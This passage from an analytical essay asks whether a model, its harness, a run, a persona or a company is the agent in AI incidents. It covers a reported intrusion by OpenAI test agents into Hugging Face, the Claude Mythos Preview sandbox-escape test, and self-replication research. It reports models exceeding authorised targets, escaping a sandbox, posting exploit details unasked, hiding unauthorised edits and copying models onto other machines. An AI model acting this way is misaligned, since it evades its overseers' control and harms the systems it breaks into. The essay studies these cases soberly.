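Cal Newport's answer is that the model, at least, is not the agent. He gave it in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several news outlets had reported that the agents went rogue. Set out in steps, Newport's argument is:

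1. A language model only generates likely next tokens in response to a prompt.
2. Breaking into a computer requires something to run commands.
3. A separate program, the harness, runs the commands.
4. So the model cannot break into anything.

Newport claims that a model cannot break into anything "on its own." With that qualification, the claim is undisputed, because weights on a disk do nothing until other software runs them. But OpenAI had connected the model to a harness, and relying on other software doesn't by itself rule out the model as the agent, any more than it rules out a person at a keyboard. To conclude that the model didn't break into Hugging Face, Newport must also assume that whatever runs the commands is what breaks in.

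Newport's description of the event makes that premise hard to accept. He writes that the model came up with a "quirky (but rational)" plan to break into a Hugging Face server, and that the harness "dutifully attempted to execute" it. On this account, the model's output supplied both the target and the method. If one person planned a burglary in that much detail and another carried it out step by step, few people would say the planner had only produced words. Elsewhere in the post, he warns that "unpredictable autonomous hacking systems" might attack unintended targets, which attributes such attacks to the model and harness together.

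Newport also describes a harness that calls the model whenever it needs code. In some harnesses, a programmer does write the sequence of steps and leave gaps for the model to fill, so the program determines most of what happens. But in the coding harnesses described earlier, the model's output specifies each command, and the harness contains no plan. His description therefore fits only some systems, although the model "only generates tokens" in all of them. His main practical point, that OpenAI ran an unpredictable system without enough restrictions, doesn't depend on the argument about tokens.

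### The comparison with a brain

One reply to Newport is that a brain can't move anything by itself either, because it only sends signals along nerves to muscles. Yet when a burglar breaks a window, nobody says that his arm did it and his brain only generated signals.

The comparison between a model and a brain holds in two respects. The model mostly determines the sequence of commands in a coding run, as the brain mostly determines the sequence of a person's movements. Cutting the connection also has a similar result. A person with a severed spinal cord can still decide to lift an arm, and a model whose harness blocks every command can still output `rm -r cache`.

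However, we normally say that the burglar, not his brain, broke the window. The comparison therefore supports attributing the deletion to the model and harness together. This counts against Newport's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the model did the deleting.

A harness can also do work that the brain does in a person. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model receives only the part of the record that the harness passes on, and keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the harness puts back into its input. Memory, recovery from errors and the decision to stop can all depend on the harness. The paper therefore describes the harness as the controller and the model as a policy it governs, meaning a rule that gives probabilities for the next move in each situation. If this is right, the harness is comparable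 to part of the brain as well as to muscle.

Harnesses differ in how much of the brain's work they do. mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small coding harness, gives the model one shell tool and does nothing to manage the text as it grows. Claude Code adds file tools, lengthy standing instructions and automatic summaries. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the two on 447 programming tasks. Averaged over four models, the harnesses' success rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. A harness as small as mini-SWE-agent does little controlling, so the comparison with muscles is close.

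The comparison with a brain and body fails most clearly in how the parts are paired. A brain develops with one body and keeps it for life, whereas the same weights can serve thousands of harnesses at once, and a user can often replace the model in a harness between two messages. We may therefore need to ask which combination of model and harness we mean, which we rarely have to do with people.

### Five candidates

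The table compares five things that someone might name as the agent if the disk-space run had deleted the user's `downloads` folder. The "character" is the helpful assistant that seems to be speaking when the output contains the word "I".

| Candidate | What persists | What selects the steps | What someone could change to prevent the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same file, for all users, until the developer replaces it | They give probabilities, but only for a text that something else supplies | The training, or the choice of model |
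| A single run | The accumulated text, until the run ends | The weights applied to that text, and a random draw | The request, or the decision to let the run continue |
| The character | A recognisable manner, within a run and perhaps across runs | The model; the character is a pattern in its output | The standing instructions, or training that shapes the character |
| Model and harness | The installed software and its settings | The model's output, subject to the harness's rules | The tools, permissions, sandbox and approval prompts |
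| The organisation | Staff, contracts and a legal identity | Its staff set the conditions but choose no individual command | Any of the above, and whether to run the system at all |

The philosopher David Chalmers examines the first few of these in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), a paper about chatbots. He argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief. This is Dennett's test again, but Chalmers doesn't claim that passing it amounts to real belief. He calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" in a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), and says that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the shape of the apartment. So calling the disk-space assistant a quasi-agent leaves open whether it acted, but the term lets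 Chalmers ask which thing has the quasi-beliefs.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists Chalmers's five requirements. The candidate must actually process the inputs and produce the outputs, it must last through the conversation, the beliefs and desires attributed to it must be coherent, they must match the ones it appears to have, and it must be a single unified system. Chalmers rejects the model itself, meaning the abstract function defined by its weights, because it doesn't change during a conversation and produces very different behaviour in different contexts. Newport similarly calls malicious intent "nonsensical" because a language model has a static architecture, but that is true of the weights and not of the text of a run.

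The hardware is no better a candidate, because successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in different states, and a single chip may process several conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* retells Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world yet is a real, lasting thing that a customer can put items into. The corresponding candidate is a *virtual instance*, the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever machines do the computing. But companies sometimes switch models in the middle of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore settles on a *thread*, a series of instances in which each receives the conversational history from the one before.

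A run of an AI agent is close to what Chalmers calls a thread, a series of instances linked by their conversational history. The harness passes this history from one instance to the next. When the harness shortens a long history, it is unclear whether the same thread continues, because the next instance receives only part of it.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next, and that this is far too little to make a lasting mind. They reply that a model carries much more information forward. For each token, it computes lists of numbers that it can use when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, an older and much smaller model than today's leading ones, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links to the 100 earlier tokens. Beckmann and Butlin take this as support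 for the virtual instance, even when a company switches models partway through.

The number of links doesn't settle the matter, because the model computes them from the text and its weights. If a server discards the links, it can recompute them when it receives the same text again. Birch could answer that the links therefore add nothing to what the transcript and weights already determine. Congdon goes further. He expects that a text would stay coherent even if two different models took turns producing its tokens, though he hasn't tested this, and he concludes that a thread exists only token by token, if at all.

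We can use the run's text to explain why `downloads` became likely on this laptop at this moment, which we can't do from the weights alone. That is one clear reason to treat the run as the agent that deleted the folder. But a run has usually ended before anyone could correct or punish it.

### The character in the text

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed describing a chatbot as playing a role. They compare it with a player in the game of 20 questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start, but a model never settles on one. Every object that fits the answers so far remains possible, and each new answer rules some out. They suggest that a conversation likewise narrows the range of characters the model could be playing. They add that they don't mean the model explicitly represents these characters.

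On this account, "I deleted the cache folder" is a line spoken by the character of a helpful assistant. Shanahan notes in a footnote to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that one attraction of the idea is that it lets people use human terms for a model "with a degree of impunity". We can say the assistant wanted to free some space, much as we say Hamlet wanted revenge, without implying that anyone outside the story wanted it.

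The folder was really deleted, and a fictional assistant can't delete a real folder. If an actor playing a poisoner pours real poison into a colleague's glass, the death isn't part of the play, and we ask what the actor did. Similarly, the role-play account still requires us to examine whatever produces the assistant's performance, and it leaves open whether that is an agent.

The character may still help to predict what the system will do. Beckmann and Butlin review experiments in which models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gave broadly malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Other researchers have found directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to character traits. On this evidence, characters are more than a reader's interpretation, because engineers can locate part of their basis in the model and change it. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two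 candidates to Chalmers's list: a persona within one run and a persona across all of a model's runs. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) similarly suggests that a character's continuity may matter even if the thing that bears it changes.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) instead locates characters in the exchange between a person and a model, which it compares to a role-playing game such as Dungeons & Dragons, where several players sustain a character together. The comparison suits a long chat better than the disk-space run, where the user typed five words and most of the later text was commands and their output.

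The choice of unit can also affect the system. *The Artificial Self* (2026) reports that telling an AI to identify with a different unit, such as a persona or a whole family of models, can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. The instruction can have this effect even if it is incorrect. For example, a model told that it is a whole family of models is still running on one text at a time.

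### The organisation, and the number of agents

Eryk Salvaggio, a writer on technology, attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI, which set up the test. In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, he argues that the word "rogue" hides the company's decisions about safeguards, tasks and monitoring. The news site Advance warns that companies could use the phrase "the AI attacked on its own" as an alibi. It compares the model to an engine and the AI agent to the whole vehicle, "complete with steering wheel and keys".

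These are good reasons for including the organisation in any account of the event, but they don't show that it selected the commands. Salvaggio himself writes that nobody sat at a computer and ordered an attack on Hugging Face. Like the user who saved the rule for `rm`, a company can be responsible for something it didn't do. Anyone who calls the organisation the agent would have to argue that setting the conditions counts as carrying out the attack, as it would if OpenAI's staff had intended it.

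Salvaggio also objects to how reports counted the agents. "1,200 agents", he writes, "is one model, run 1,200 times", and readers may wrongly imagine 1,200 separately designed systems. But his essay also says that OpenAI was testing two models and that one of them accounted for about 95 percent of the agents, which would be roughly 1,140 runs of one model and 60 of the other.

Counting sets of weights therefore gives two agents, counting runs gives about 1,200, and counting companies gives one. Counting characters gives no definite number, since it's unclear whether two runs with the same manner share a character or have one each. These counts are all consistent with the facts, and 1,200 is correct in the engineering sense of "agent".

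The choice matters when people draw conclusions from the number. Salvaggio says that a thousand agents can mean a thousand chances to catch a mistake or one mistake made a thousand times. Suppose each of the 1,200 runs has one chance in a thousand of producing a command that the company would object to. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent. If the runs all do the same thing, there is a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,200 produce such a command, and otherwise none does. The expected number of bad runs is 1.2 in both cases.

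His correction has a limit, because runs of the same model can receive different texts and produce different commands. In the July test, runs also left notes that other runs read, so one run could pass on information another lacked. Tracing how information spread therefore requires counting runs separately, though the weights still matter for judging whether a second opinion was independent.

### How much each part contributes

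Engineers often ask how much each part contributes to success instead of which part is the agent. They change the model while keeping the harness fixed, or the reverse, and compare the results. In a hypothetical experiment of this kind, two models each attempt the same tasks in two harnesses.

| | Old harness | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% |
| Better model | 40% | 90% |

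Changing only the harness adds 10 percentage points to the original 10 percent, and changing only the model adds 30. If the two improvements added up, making both would give 10 + 10 + 30 = 50 percent, but the actual figure is 90. The extra 40 points are the *interaction*, which appears only when the better model and the better harness are used together. Perhaps the better harness keeps long notes that the old model can't use.

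It isn't obvious how to divide those 40 points between the model and the harness. One common method is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which averages what each improvement adds over every order in which the improvements could be made. If the model is improved first, it adds 30 points and the harness then adds 50. If the harness is improved first, it adds 10 and the model then adds 70. The model's share is therefore (30 + 70) / 2 = 50 points and the harness's share is (50 + 10) / 2 = 30, which together make up the full rise of 80 points. Each share equals what that part adds alone plus half of the 40-point interaction.

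Other rules give different shares. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests models and harnesses on medical tasks, measures variation by squared differences from the average and defines the "harness share" as the part due to the harness plus the whole interaction. In the invented example, the harness share is 34 percent, and the same rule gives the model 76 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because both include the interaction. The size of the interaction also depends on whether improvements are expected to add or multiply. The better harness doubles the old model's success rate and the better model quadruples it. If the improvements multiply, the two together should reach 80 percent, which leaves only 10 points to attribute to the interaction.

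The shares also depend on the baseline, meaning the system we compare the final one with. Suppose we compare the better harness with no harness, and neither model can complete any task without one. The 10 and 40 in the table both become 0, while the final system still succeeds 90 percent of the time. The model contributes nothing if we add it first and 70 points if we add it second, so its share is the average, 35. The harness contributes 20 or 90, so its share is 55. The harness now has the larger share, even though the final system is the same.

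Newport uses a baseline of this kind when describing a model "on its own". He removes the harness entirely and finds that the model achieves nothing, but a harness without a model would also achieve nothing. If the baseline lacks both parts and each is useless alone, the Shapley shares are 45 points each, whatever the task and however good either part is. Such a comparison shows that both parts are necessary but can't show which matters more.

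### Experiments that change one part

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published one of the largest differences in a leading model's scores between harnesses. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of simple computer games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. Those scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which governs how much intermediate text the model produces, so the fair comparison is between harnesses at the same setting.

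| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference is mainly in what the harness preserves. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long histories by a method OpenAI designed. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with this harness and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The harness therefore partly determines what persists through a run, which is the property Chalmers and Birch disagree about.

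OpenAI had described the mechanism two months earlier for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

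The model made a large difference too. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent on the non-public games and Astra scored 62.7, a difference of 54.9 points. Changing the harness for Astra at maximum effort added 35.9 points. Shapley shares can't be calculated from these numbers because Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same games is missing. OpenAI's figure of 38.3 comes from a different set of games. Many news reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, and so credited the model with a gain that came from changing both the model and the harness.

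Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of three models and three harnesses, running each twice on 100 programming tasks. The first harness was minimal. The second added compressed histories and retries, and the third added checks on the output and a way to return to an earlier state. Moving from the first harness to the third raised the models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points. They conclude that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are similarly capable.

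That proviso is important because the researchers chose three models that were close together on a leaderboard and designed three harnesses to differ, so the result was likely to favour the harness. They also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons. Three of these reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, which is one success across two runs of 100 tasks.

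Liu and Han tested how much of a harness's apparent effect is due to chance. They ran seven models in three harnesses as shipped and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same model in the same harness. No harness was consistently best. The choice of model mattered far more. In Claude Code, the weakest model passed 10 or 11 of the 45 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37.

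They did find strong effects for particular pairs of model and harness. With one model, a harness called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had reached the maximum length. With another model, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. These interactions resemble the one in the invented example, except that here the same harness helps one model and hinders another. A poor connection between a harness and a benchmark can also produce large gaps. In one study that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one.

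In two wider comparisons, scores varied more with the model than with the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed scores from many benchmarks and found the range of effects 5.2 times as large for models as for harnesses. Liu and Han report that *Agents' Last Exam* found a spread of 16.8 points among twelve models in one harness and 4.9 points among five harnesses with one model, mostly from single runs.

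These results are compatible because they come from different baselines. Researchers find that the model matters most when they compare a weak model with a strong one in three well-made harnesses, and that the harness matters most when they compare similar models in a bare harness and an elaborate one. Attributing some percentage of performance to the harness therefore means little without specifying which models and harnesses were tested. The evidence for attributing the July intrusion mainly to the harness is even weaker, since none of these experiments varied the parts of that system.

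### Performance and deeds

Most of these experiments measure whether a system succeeds, which can hide how it did so. Liu and Han first ran their tests with web access. In 71 percent of those trials with the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the system fetched the published fix for the problem from the code-sharing site GitHub. Liu and Han discarded the results and blocked the network. This removed that route without requiring a change to the model or the harness, which is a reason to count the environment as part of the system too.

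After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none. If the figures hold up elsewhere, the choice of model can greatly affect whether a run stays within its limits. However, the figures are OpenAI's own, from a test it built itself. OpenAI also mentions running without production safeguards only for Sol, so the model may not have been the only difference.

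Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show how much each part influenced a result, but not which part acted. Among pianists of equal skill, changing the piano may affect the judges' marks more than changing the pianist, but the pianist still gives the performance. Someone can also be an agent even if removing their contribution would not change the result. If two people each pour a lethal dose into the same cup, the drink would still be lethal with either dose removed, yet each of them has poisoned it.

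Zhang and colleagues partly accept the objection that separating a model from its harness is artificial. They reply that people who use an AI agent can judge it as a whole, but people who compare models need to isolate the model's contribution. Their method does this, and engineers can also use it to decide which part to change. It can't establish who or what deleted a folder. In the disk-space example, the `cache` folder would probably have been deleted even if the harness had blocked `rm`. If contribution is measured by the difference a part makes, `rm` contributed almost nothing to the loss, even though it was the program that deleted the folder.

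## What it means to say that an AI model escaped

Saying that a language model escaped doesn't by itself imply that the model had a plan. Animals and prisoners usually escape on purpose, but gas also escapes from pipes and heat escapes through roofs, and neither has any wish to leave. Many readers will still think of a prisoner. Fortune (2026) objected in August that models now "escape" as if they were prisoners looking for a way to a forbidden outside world.

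In 1991 the linguist David Dowty proposed five agent-like properties that a verb's meaning may require of its subject. They help to separate what a sentence like "the model escaped" asserts from what it suggests. *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'* (Levin 2019) gives "assassinate" as a verb that requires all five and "see" as one that requires far fewer. By the same test, "escape from" requires two.

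| Property of the subject | "assassinate" | "see" | "escape from" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volition: it takes part by choice | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Sentience: it has some notion of the other thing involved | Required | Required | Not required |
| It causes an event or a change in something else | Required | Not required | Not required |
| It moves relative to something else | Required | Not required | Required |
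| It exists independently of the event | Required | Required | Required |

People therefore infer the planning in "the prisoner escaped" from what they know about prisoners. The verb itself conveys only that the prisoner moved and that something had been holding the prisoner in. "The model chose to escape" is a much stronger claim because it adds volition, which on Dowty's account only a sentient thing can have. He thought sentience was a matter of degree and mentioned computers and intelligent animals as examples.

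A subject with two of Dowty's properties takes the same position in a sentence as a subject with all five, which may affect what readers infer. *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects*, a 2006 paper in the journal Cognition, asked people to rate the subjects and objects of sentences on these properties. With real verbs, people rated the subjects as more agent-like than the objects. Someone who writes "the model escaped" may therefore lead readers to infer that the model chose to escape, without having said so.

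### Five events that reports call an escape

If "escaped" means that something moved, we should be able to say what moved. Advance says that the "escaped" agent in the Hugging Face intrusion went from one set of permissions to another while still running on machines that people supplied. Reports use "escaped" for at least five kinds of event.

| Event | What moves | What stays | What would establish it |
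|---|---|---|---|
| Commands reach a forbidden network | Requests and replies | The weights, the harness and usually every running program | Connection logs, preferably from the receiving end too |
| A process leaves its sandbox | A running program's reach, so that it can read or change things outside | The weights, often on a different computer | Files or programs outside the sandbox that trace back to the confined process |
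| Someone or something copies the weights out | A copy of a file | The original file, in working order | A matching file elsewhere and a record of the transfer |
| A copy runs and sustains itself elsewhere | Weights, harness and instructions | The original system | The copy still works, and keeps its access to computers, after the original goes offline |
| The operators can no longer stop the system | Possibly nothing | Possibly everything | Serious attempts to stop it fail |

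Leaving a sandbox is easy to confuse with reaching a forbidden network, but either can happen without the other. The network block in Wiesen's first Codex prototype was only advisory, so commands could have reached a forbidden network without any process leaving the sandbox. A process could also leave its sandbox on a computer that has no network connection.

The word "escape" describes copied weights poorly because it implies leaving, and the original file is still where it was. Finding a copy elsewhere also doesn't reveal who made it. If an employee or an outside intruder took the file, "theft" or "leak" would be more accurate. When a developer has published the weights, as with an open-weight model, a copy on a stranger's computer is normal.

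To keep running, a copy of a model would need access to a computer with enough memory, and someone would have to pay for that computer or its use would have to go unnoticed. Even then, its operators might shut the copy down within minutes if they knew where it was.

The last event in the table is about people's control over a system and needn't involve any movement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) explains that the agents in the July intrusion reached the public internet while their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so someone could always have shut them down. Fortune had made a similar point in July, saying that a model nobody could locate or shut off would be a different and harder problem. But people have to know that they should shut a system down, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the intrusion until days later. Operators may also hesitate to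 turn off a data centre that many customers depend on.

### The Claude Mythos Preview test

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. It describes a test in which an earlier version of the model could use a sandboxed computer. A simulated user told the model to try to escape from the sandbox and find a way to send a message to the researcher in charge.

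Anthropic had set up the computer to reach only a few chosen services. The model got around this limit and gained broad access to the internet, and the researcher received an unexpected email. Up to this point, the model was doing what it had been told to do. The result shows that the model could defeat this particular sandbox, which Anthropic calls a potentially dangerous capability, but it isn't evidence that the model would try without being told to.

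The model then posted details of how it had got out on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic describes this as a "concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success", but that purpose is Anthropic's interpretation of the posts. Security researchers often publish accounts of the flaws they find, and a model trained on many such accounts might produce another one because it is a likely next step.

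The test clearly involved the first of the five events. Anthropic calls it a "requested sandbox escape" in a heading and adds in a footnote that it "does not demonstrate the model fully escaping containment". The weights were on a separate system with stronger security, and the model showed no ability to reach them or any of Anthropic's internal services. In other tests, an early version of the model refused to help copy weights out, even under pressure.

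Only some later accounts mention that the model was following instructions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* states that the model had instructions to get past the network restrictions and contact a researcher, and it describes the result without the word "escape". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* lists "reckless, deceptive, and unauthorized actions", the first of which is that the model "escaped a constrained environment". A reader of that passage would take the escape for a violation, although the model had been told to attempt it.

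The AI Commons' *The Anthropic scam?*, a polemic against the company, goes too far in the other direction. It claims that the AI "did not escape" and that Anthropic let it out on a leash. It also treats the public posts as part of the task, saying the model had been told to find ways of demonstrating its success. Anthropic's account mentions only an instruction to get out and contact the researcher.

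Less famous incidents in the system card are better evidence about whether a model will leave a sandbox without being told to. While working on users' tasks, earlier versions of the model searched for login details and tried to get around their sandboxes, and several times they reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Some of these attempts came after an explicit warning. Anthropic is "fairly confident" that they were attempts to finish the user's task by unwanted means and did not serve a hidden goal. It also says that all the severe incidents involved earlier versions. Both judgments come from the model's developer, although it had little to gain from publishing the incidents in such detail.

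### Misbehaving and evading control

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the economist Samuel Hammond reserves the term "rogue AI" for an AI that has escaped its servers and is taking action to evade human control. He distinguishes this from an AI that merely misbehaves, as in July. None of these incidents involved a rogue AI in his sense.

The two parts of this definition require different evidence. An investigator would need to find a copy of the system running somewhere else to show that it has left its servers. Showing that it is evading control would also require evidence that its outputs are directed at avoiding detection or shutdown, which a record of file transfers can't provide.

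Either part can occur without the other. A copy that spreads because it was instructed to has left its original servers, but it may do nothing to hide. The Mythos system card describes an earlier version that edited files without permission and then kept the edits out of the project's change history. This was a small act of concealment, and the model's weights never left Anthropic's computers.

Under Hammond's definition, the second system misbehaved but did not escape. The same would be true of a system that stayed in its data centre and hid its activity from its developer for a year, which is a serious objection to requiring departure. The requirement does have a practical justification, because a developer whose model is running on other people's computers can no longer use the simplest remedy, cutting the power.

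Other writers say that a model "escaped" or went "rogue" without requiring that its weights leave. Astral Codex Ten itself describes the July intrusion as a misaligned AI "going rogue", and the Foundation for American Innovation writes that the system had "gone rogue" just before explaining that its weights never left. Neither disagrees with Hammond about where the weights were. Scientific American writes that the agent "escaped a test environment" but questions "rogue" because the word suggests rebellion or malice.

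### Evidence on self-replication

A system replicates itself if it installs a working copy of itself on another computer. This would involve both copying the weights and running the copy elsewhere, so researchers treat it as an early sign that operators could lose control. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests parts of the process with a benchmark called RepliBench, whose tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

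On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 percent. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping access to the computer it ran on. AISI judged that models were unlikely at that time to succeed in real conditions. Its figures are now more than a year old, and later models are considerably more capable.

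A system can score well on separate tasks and still have a low chance of completing the whole sequence. If it has a 60 percent chance of passing each of four independent stages, its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. Real stages depend on each other, however. Saving a password in the wrong place at one stage can cause the system to fail another stage that it would have passed in a separate test, though a system that detects the mistake may be able to recover.

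Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence on computers they had deliberately made easy to break into. The largest open-weight model they tested, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, refused in 77 of 124 runs and produced a working copy in 9 of the other 47, or 19 percent. Its success rate at each step averaged 85 percent, counting only runs that had passed the previous step. In another experiment, a smaller model started a chain of copies across four computers on three continents, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

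Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, installing a working copy of the Qwen model in 29 of the 36 runs that it did not refuse. Opus 4.6 itself runs on its provider's computers, and the researchers had no copy of its weights to give it. The result shows that Claude can install another model on a computer it has broken into, which is a worrying ability but is not self-replication.

These experiments also made the task much easier than it would be in real conditions. Each target had one simple flaw, none of the usual defences, and the login details needed for further access. Air and colleagues identified the target for the model and told it to copy itself. They did not test whether a model could find suitable computers on the internet. They expect this to be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, because few exposed servers have the hardware to run such models.

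Newer work suggests that the hardware may become less of an obstacle. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests that left out some security steps.

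Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability on the simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports Anthropic's caveat that its experiments did not show a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

If an AI model did spread by copying itself, there would be no central point at which to shut it off, though Zhou and Freeman think the number of copies might take days to double. Whether people could stop it would depend on how fast they removed copies. Suppose the number doubles in each period and defenders then remove a fraction *r* of all copies, which multiplies the number by 2(1 − *r*) per period. After ten periods, 1,000 copies would become about 6,200 if defenders removed 40 percent each time, or about 107 if they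 removed 60 percent. Testing what a model can do on a prepared computer doesn't provide an estimate of *r*. Air and colleagues point out that large file transfers and unusual use of processors could reveal a copy, but that such activity is routine wherever people run AI models.

There is less evidence on whether models would try to replicate without being told to. AISI found that there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 paper cited by Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to software that manages programs across many servers. Engineers routinely use such software to start extra copies of a program when demand is high. An attempt to replicate could therefore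 be an ordinary response to a heavy workload, and doesn't show that the model was trying to survive.

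## Tests of whether a model has goals of its own

A heavy workload can lead a model to start extra copies of a program without the model wanting anything. If we say that it *wanted* to make copies, we are also making a claim about what it would have done in other circumstances. Someone who wants a drink goes to the fridge, tries the tap if the fridge is empty, and stops looking after finding one. The desire explains these actions and lets us predict others. If a model replicated because it wanted to survive, it should make fewer attempts when nothing threatens it and try other ways of surviving when it can't make copies. If its attempts depend only on how busy the servers are, the workload is enough to explain them.

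Researchers have turned this idea into formal tests, mostly using examples of imaginary mice looking for cheese. The tests assess whether a goal guides a system's behaviour. They don't establish whether that goal is the system's own or came from its instructions, which is harder to determine.

### Goals and reflexes

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A *device* description lists responses to situations. An *agent* description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take a best step towards it. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

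P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent descriptions together gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device descriptions gave to it. One could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but this doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws predict its path better. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are short. For the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

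In the test world, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Suppose it makes ten moves, each the single best step towards the red balloon. The agent descriptions give this sequence a probability of about 1/44, or 0.023. If the triangle faced the same view and made the same move all ten times, the sequence would also be fairly predictable as a reflex, with a probability of 0.0035 under the device descriptions. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.0035), or about 87 percent. If the ten moves came in ten different situations, earlier responses would not help to predict the next one, so the device descriptions would give each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 every time. The probability of the whole sequence under those descriptions would fall to (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million, and the probability of an agent would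 rise above 99.99 percent. The moves are equally good in both cases, so the difference comes from the variety of situations.

The result depends on which descriptions the observer considers and how much weight each one gets. With unlimited computing time, a device description could even include a goal and a procedure for working out the best steps towards it, so Orseau and colleagues discuss penalising descriptions that take long to compute. Choosing between descriptions of a language model is particularly difficult, because "it continues the text as similar texts continue" is also a short description.

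### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent only when it would change its policy, or rule for choosing what to do, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails this test. The goal of stopping the water would describe the rock's effect well, but the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

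In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of slipping to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it reaches the cheese by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows how this changes with the ice and the position of the cheese.

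| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
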